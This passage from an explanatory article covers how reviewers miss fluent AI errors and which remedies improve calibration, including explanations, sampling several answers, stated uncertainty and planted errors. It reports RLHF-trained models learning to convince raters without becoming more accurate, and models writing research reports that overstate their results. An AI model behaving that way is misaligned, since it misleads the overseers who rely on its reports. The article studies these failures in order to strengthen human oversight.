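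*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased lists removed much of the benefit. The doctors who gain most from an AI system may therefore also be the worst at catching its errors.

### Raters and write-ups

Raters who miss fluent errors can also cause more of them. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters reject odd errors and accept fluent ones, training rewards the model for replacing odd errors with fluent ones, much as System B did.

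Wen and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems.

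The models in that study are several generations old, and developers now also train models on tests that a computer can mark, where fluent wording can't influence the score. The result is still relevant to work that only a person can judge, such as a summary of a legal dispute. The raters might also have done better with more time, though many real reviewers have only a few minutes.

Newer models can also make their own work look better than it is. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch AI could check the write-ups against measured gains, but a manager who reads many such reports may have only the text, and a report on a failed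 project can be as well written as one on a successful project.

### Who loses trust after an error

If a reviewer misses an AI system's error, other people may lose trust in the reviewer, the system or both. The closest evidence is about experts who made their own mistakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician performing an ultrasound scan, either alone or with an AI assistant, and combined their results with those of an earlier study on academic advising. Some of the experts made errors and then corrected them, with the AI's help if they had it.

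When the expert made errors, people trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI didn't measurably change. This makes sense, because the AI was always right. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether the two effects differed. The study therefore doesn't show that people would excuse an AI system that had misled an expert. Testing that would require showing people an expert who follows an AI's wrong advice.

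The ultrasound videos suggest that AI oversight can make a person look more competent. People rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically and 4.61 when the technician worked alone. Patients may find the monitoring reassuring whether or not the AI works well.

### Showing inconsistencies and several answers

A remedy improves calibration if it increases reviewers' rejections of wrong answers more than their rejections of right ones. If both rise equally, it has only lowered reviewers' trust. That can still be worthwhile when errors are very harmful, but it wouldn't have helped the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study much.

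Explanations are a popular remedy for overtrust, but their results have been disappointing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

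But people in the 2025 experiment relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the answer came with sources. This looks like better calibration, because an inconsistency gives the reader a reason to doubt one answer rather than the system in general. A developer who trains a model to sound consistent without making it more accurate would remove a useful warning.

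Reviewers can look for inconsistencies by asking a model the same question more than once. In *One vs. Many* (Lee et al., 2024), 252 people read one or more passages that a language model had written in answer to a question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the information better, especially if they read two passages rather than three. Showing people ten answers at once had no clear effect on trust in the smaller experiment, perhaps because ten are too many to compare.

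Asking a model for a second answer fails as a check when the model usually makes the same mistake. If 90% of its answers contain the same wrong drug limit, a second answer will usually repeat the error and may make the reviewer more confident in it.

### Expressing uncertainty

A model's answers can also include expressions of uncertainty for reviewers. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), also led by Sunnie Kim, tested this in an experiment with 404 people. First-person expressions of doubt made participants agree with a language model less often and answer medical questions more accurately, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

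In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people to judge whether statements were true, with or without an AI system's estimate of the probability. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true. When people had to make every decision themselves, seeing the estimates made them significantly more accurate. A three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well.

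However, people paid too little attention to the AI's confident estimates, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. The best policy was to let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and leave the rest to people. Under that policy, showing people the AI's estimates as well added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues found that accurate AI predictions reduced people's effort, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, but that this had little effect on the quality of their judgments.

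The participants weren't professional fact-checkers, and the policy depends on the AI's confidence reliably indicating whether a statement is true. If a system gives a false statement a 99% probability of being true, the policy removes the person who might have caught the error. The benefit of human judgment may also shrink as models improve. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best mix of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

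### Planting errors

An employer can add known errors to the outputs that reviewers check and count how many the reviewers find. This shows how well the reviewers are doing and gives them a reason to stay alert. Suppose the employer plants 50 fluent errors among System B's outputs and the reviewers find 20 (40%). If they also find 18 of the system's own fluent errors, the employer can estimate that the system made about 18 / 0.4 = 45.

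The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If the employer plants only odd errors, the reviewers will find about 90% of them. At that rate, reviewers who found 22 or 23 of System B's errors would seem to have missed only two or three, when they had missed 27 or 28.

No experiment seems to have measured how planted errors affect professional reviewers of AI-written text. The nearest evidence comes from visual searches like those at airport security. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that people missed fewer targets after short bursts of searches in which targets were frequent and feedback was given.

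The bursts worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target, which also leads to more false alarms. Planted errors might likewise make reviewers more suspicious of everything without making them better at distinguishing correct claims from errors. Feedback on fluent errors could help more if it taught reviewers which claims to look up.

### Testing people and systems together

A hospital that tests only the software would choose System B, which makes half as many errors. It would have to test the software together with the people who use it to find out that more errors reach patients with System B.

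AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes one such test. 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, with and without an AI system's prediction of an emergency. The researchers measured how well these ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% would mean that they could no longer tell emergencies from other cases.

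An average over all ten cases could have hidden this. The AI also did poorly on some cases that participants found easy without it, and its predictions misled them even on those. Highlighting the relevant data alongside the predictions made no significant difference.

The people who developed this method also wrote the article, so they have an interest in promoting it, though they acknowledge that it is slow and expensive. A joint test measures people's calibration but doesn't improve it by itself. An organisation can use the results to choose between systems and to check whether a remedy works with its own staff.

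For example, a hospital might find that a warning banner raises the share of fluent errors that reviewers catch from 40% to 50%, but also leads them to reject 100 of System B's 950 correct outputs. Reviewers would catch four or five more errors per 1,000 outputs, but someone would have to redo 100 that were already correct. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for appointment letters.
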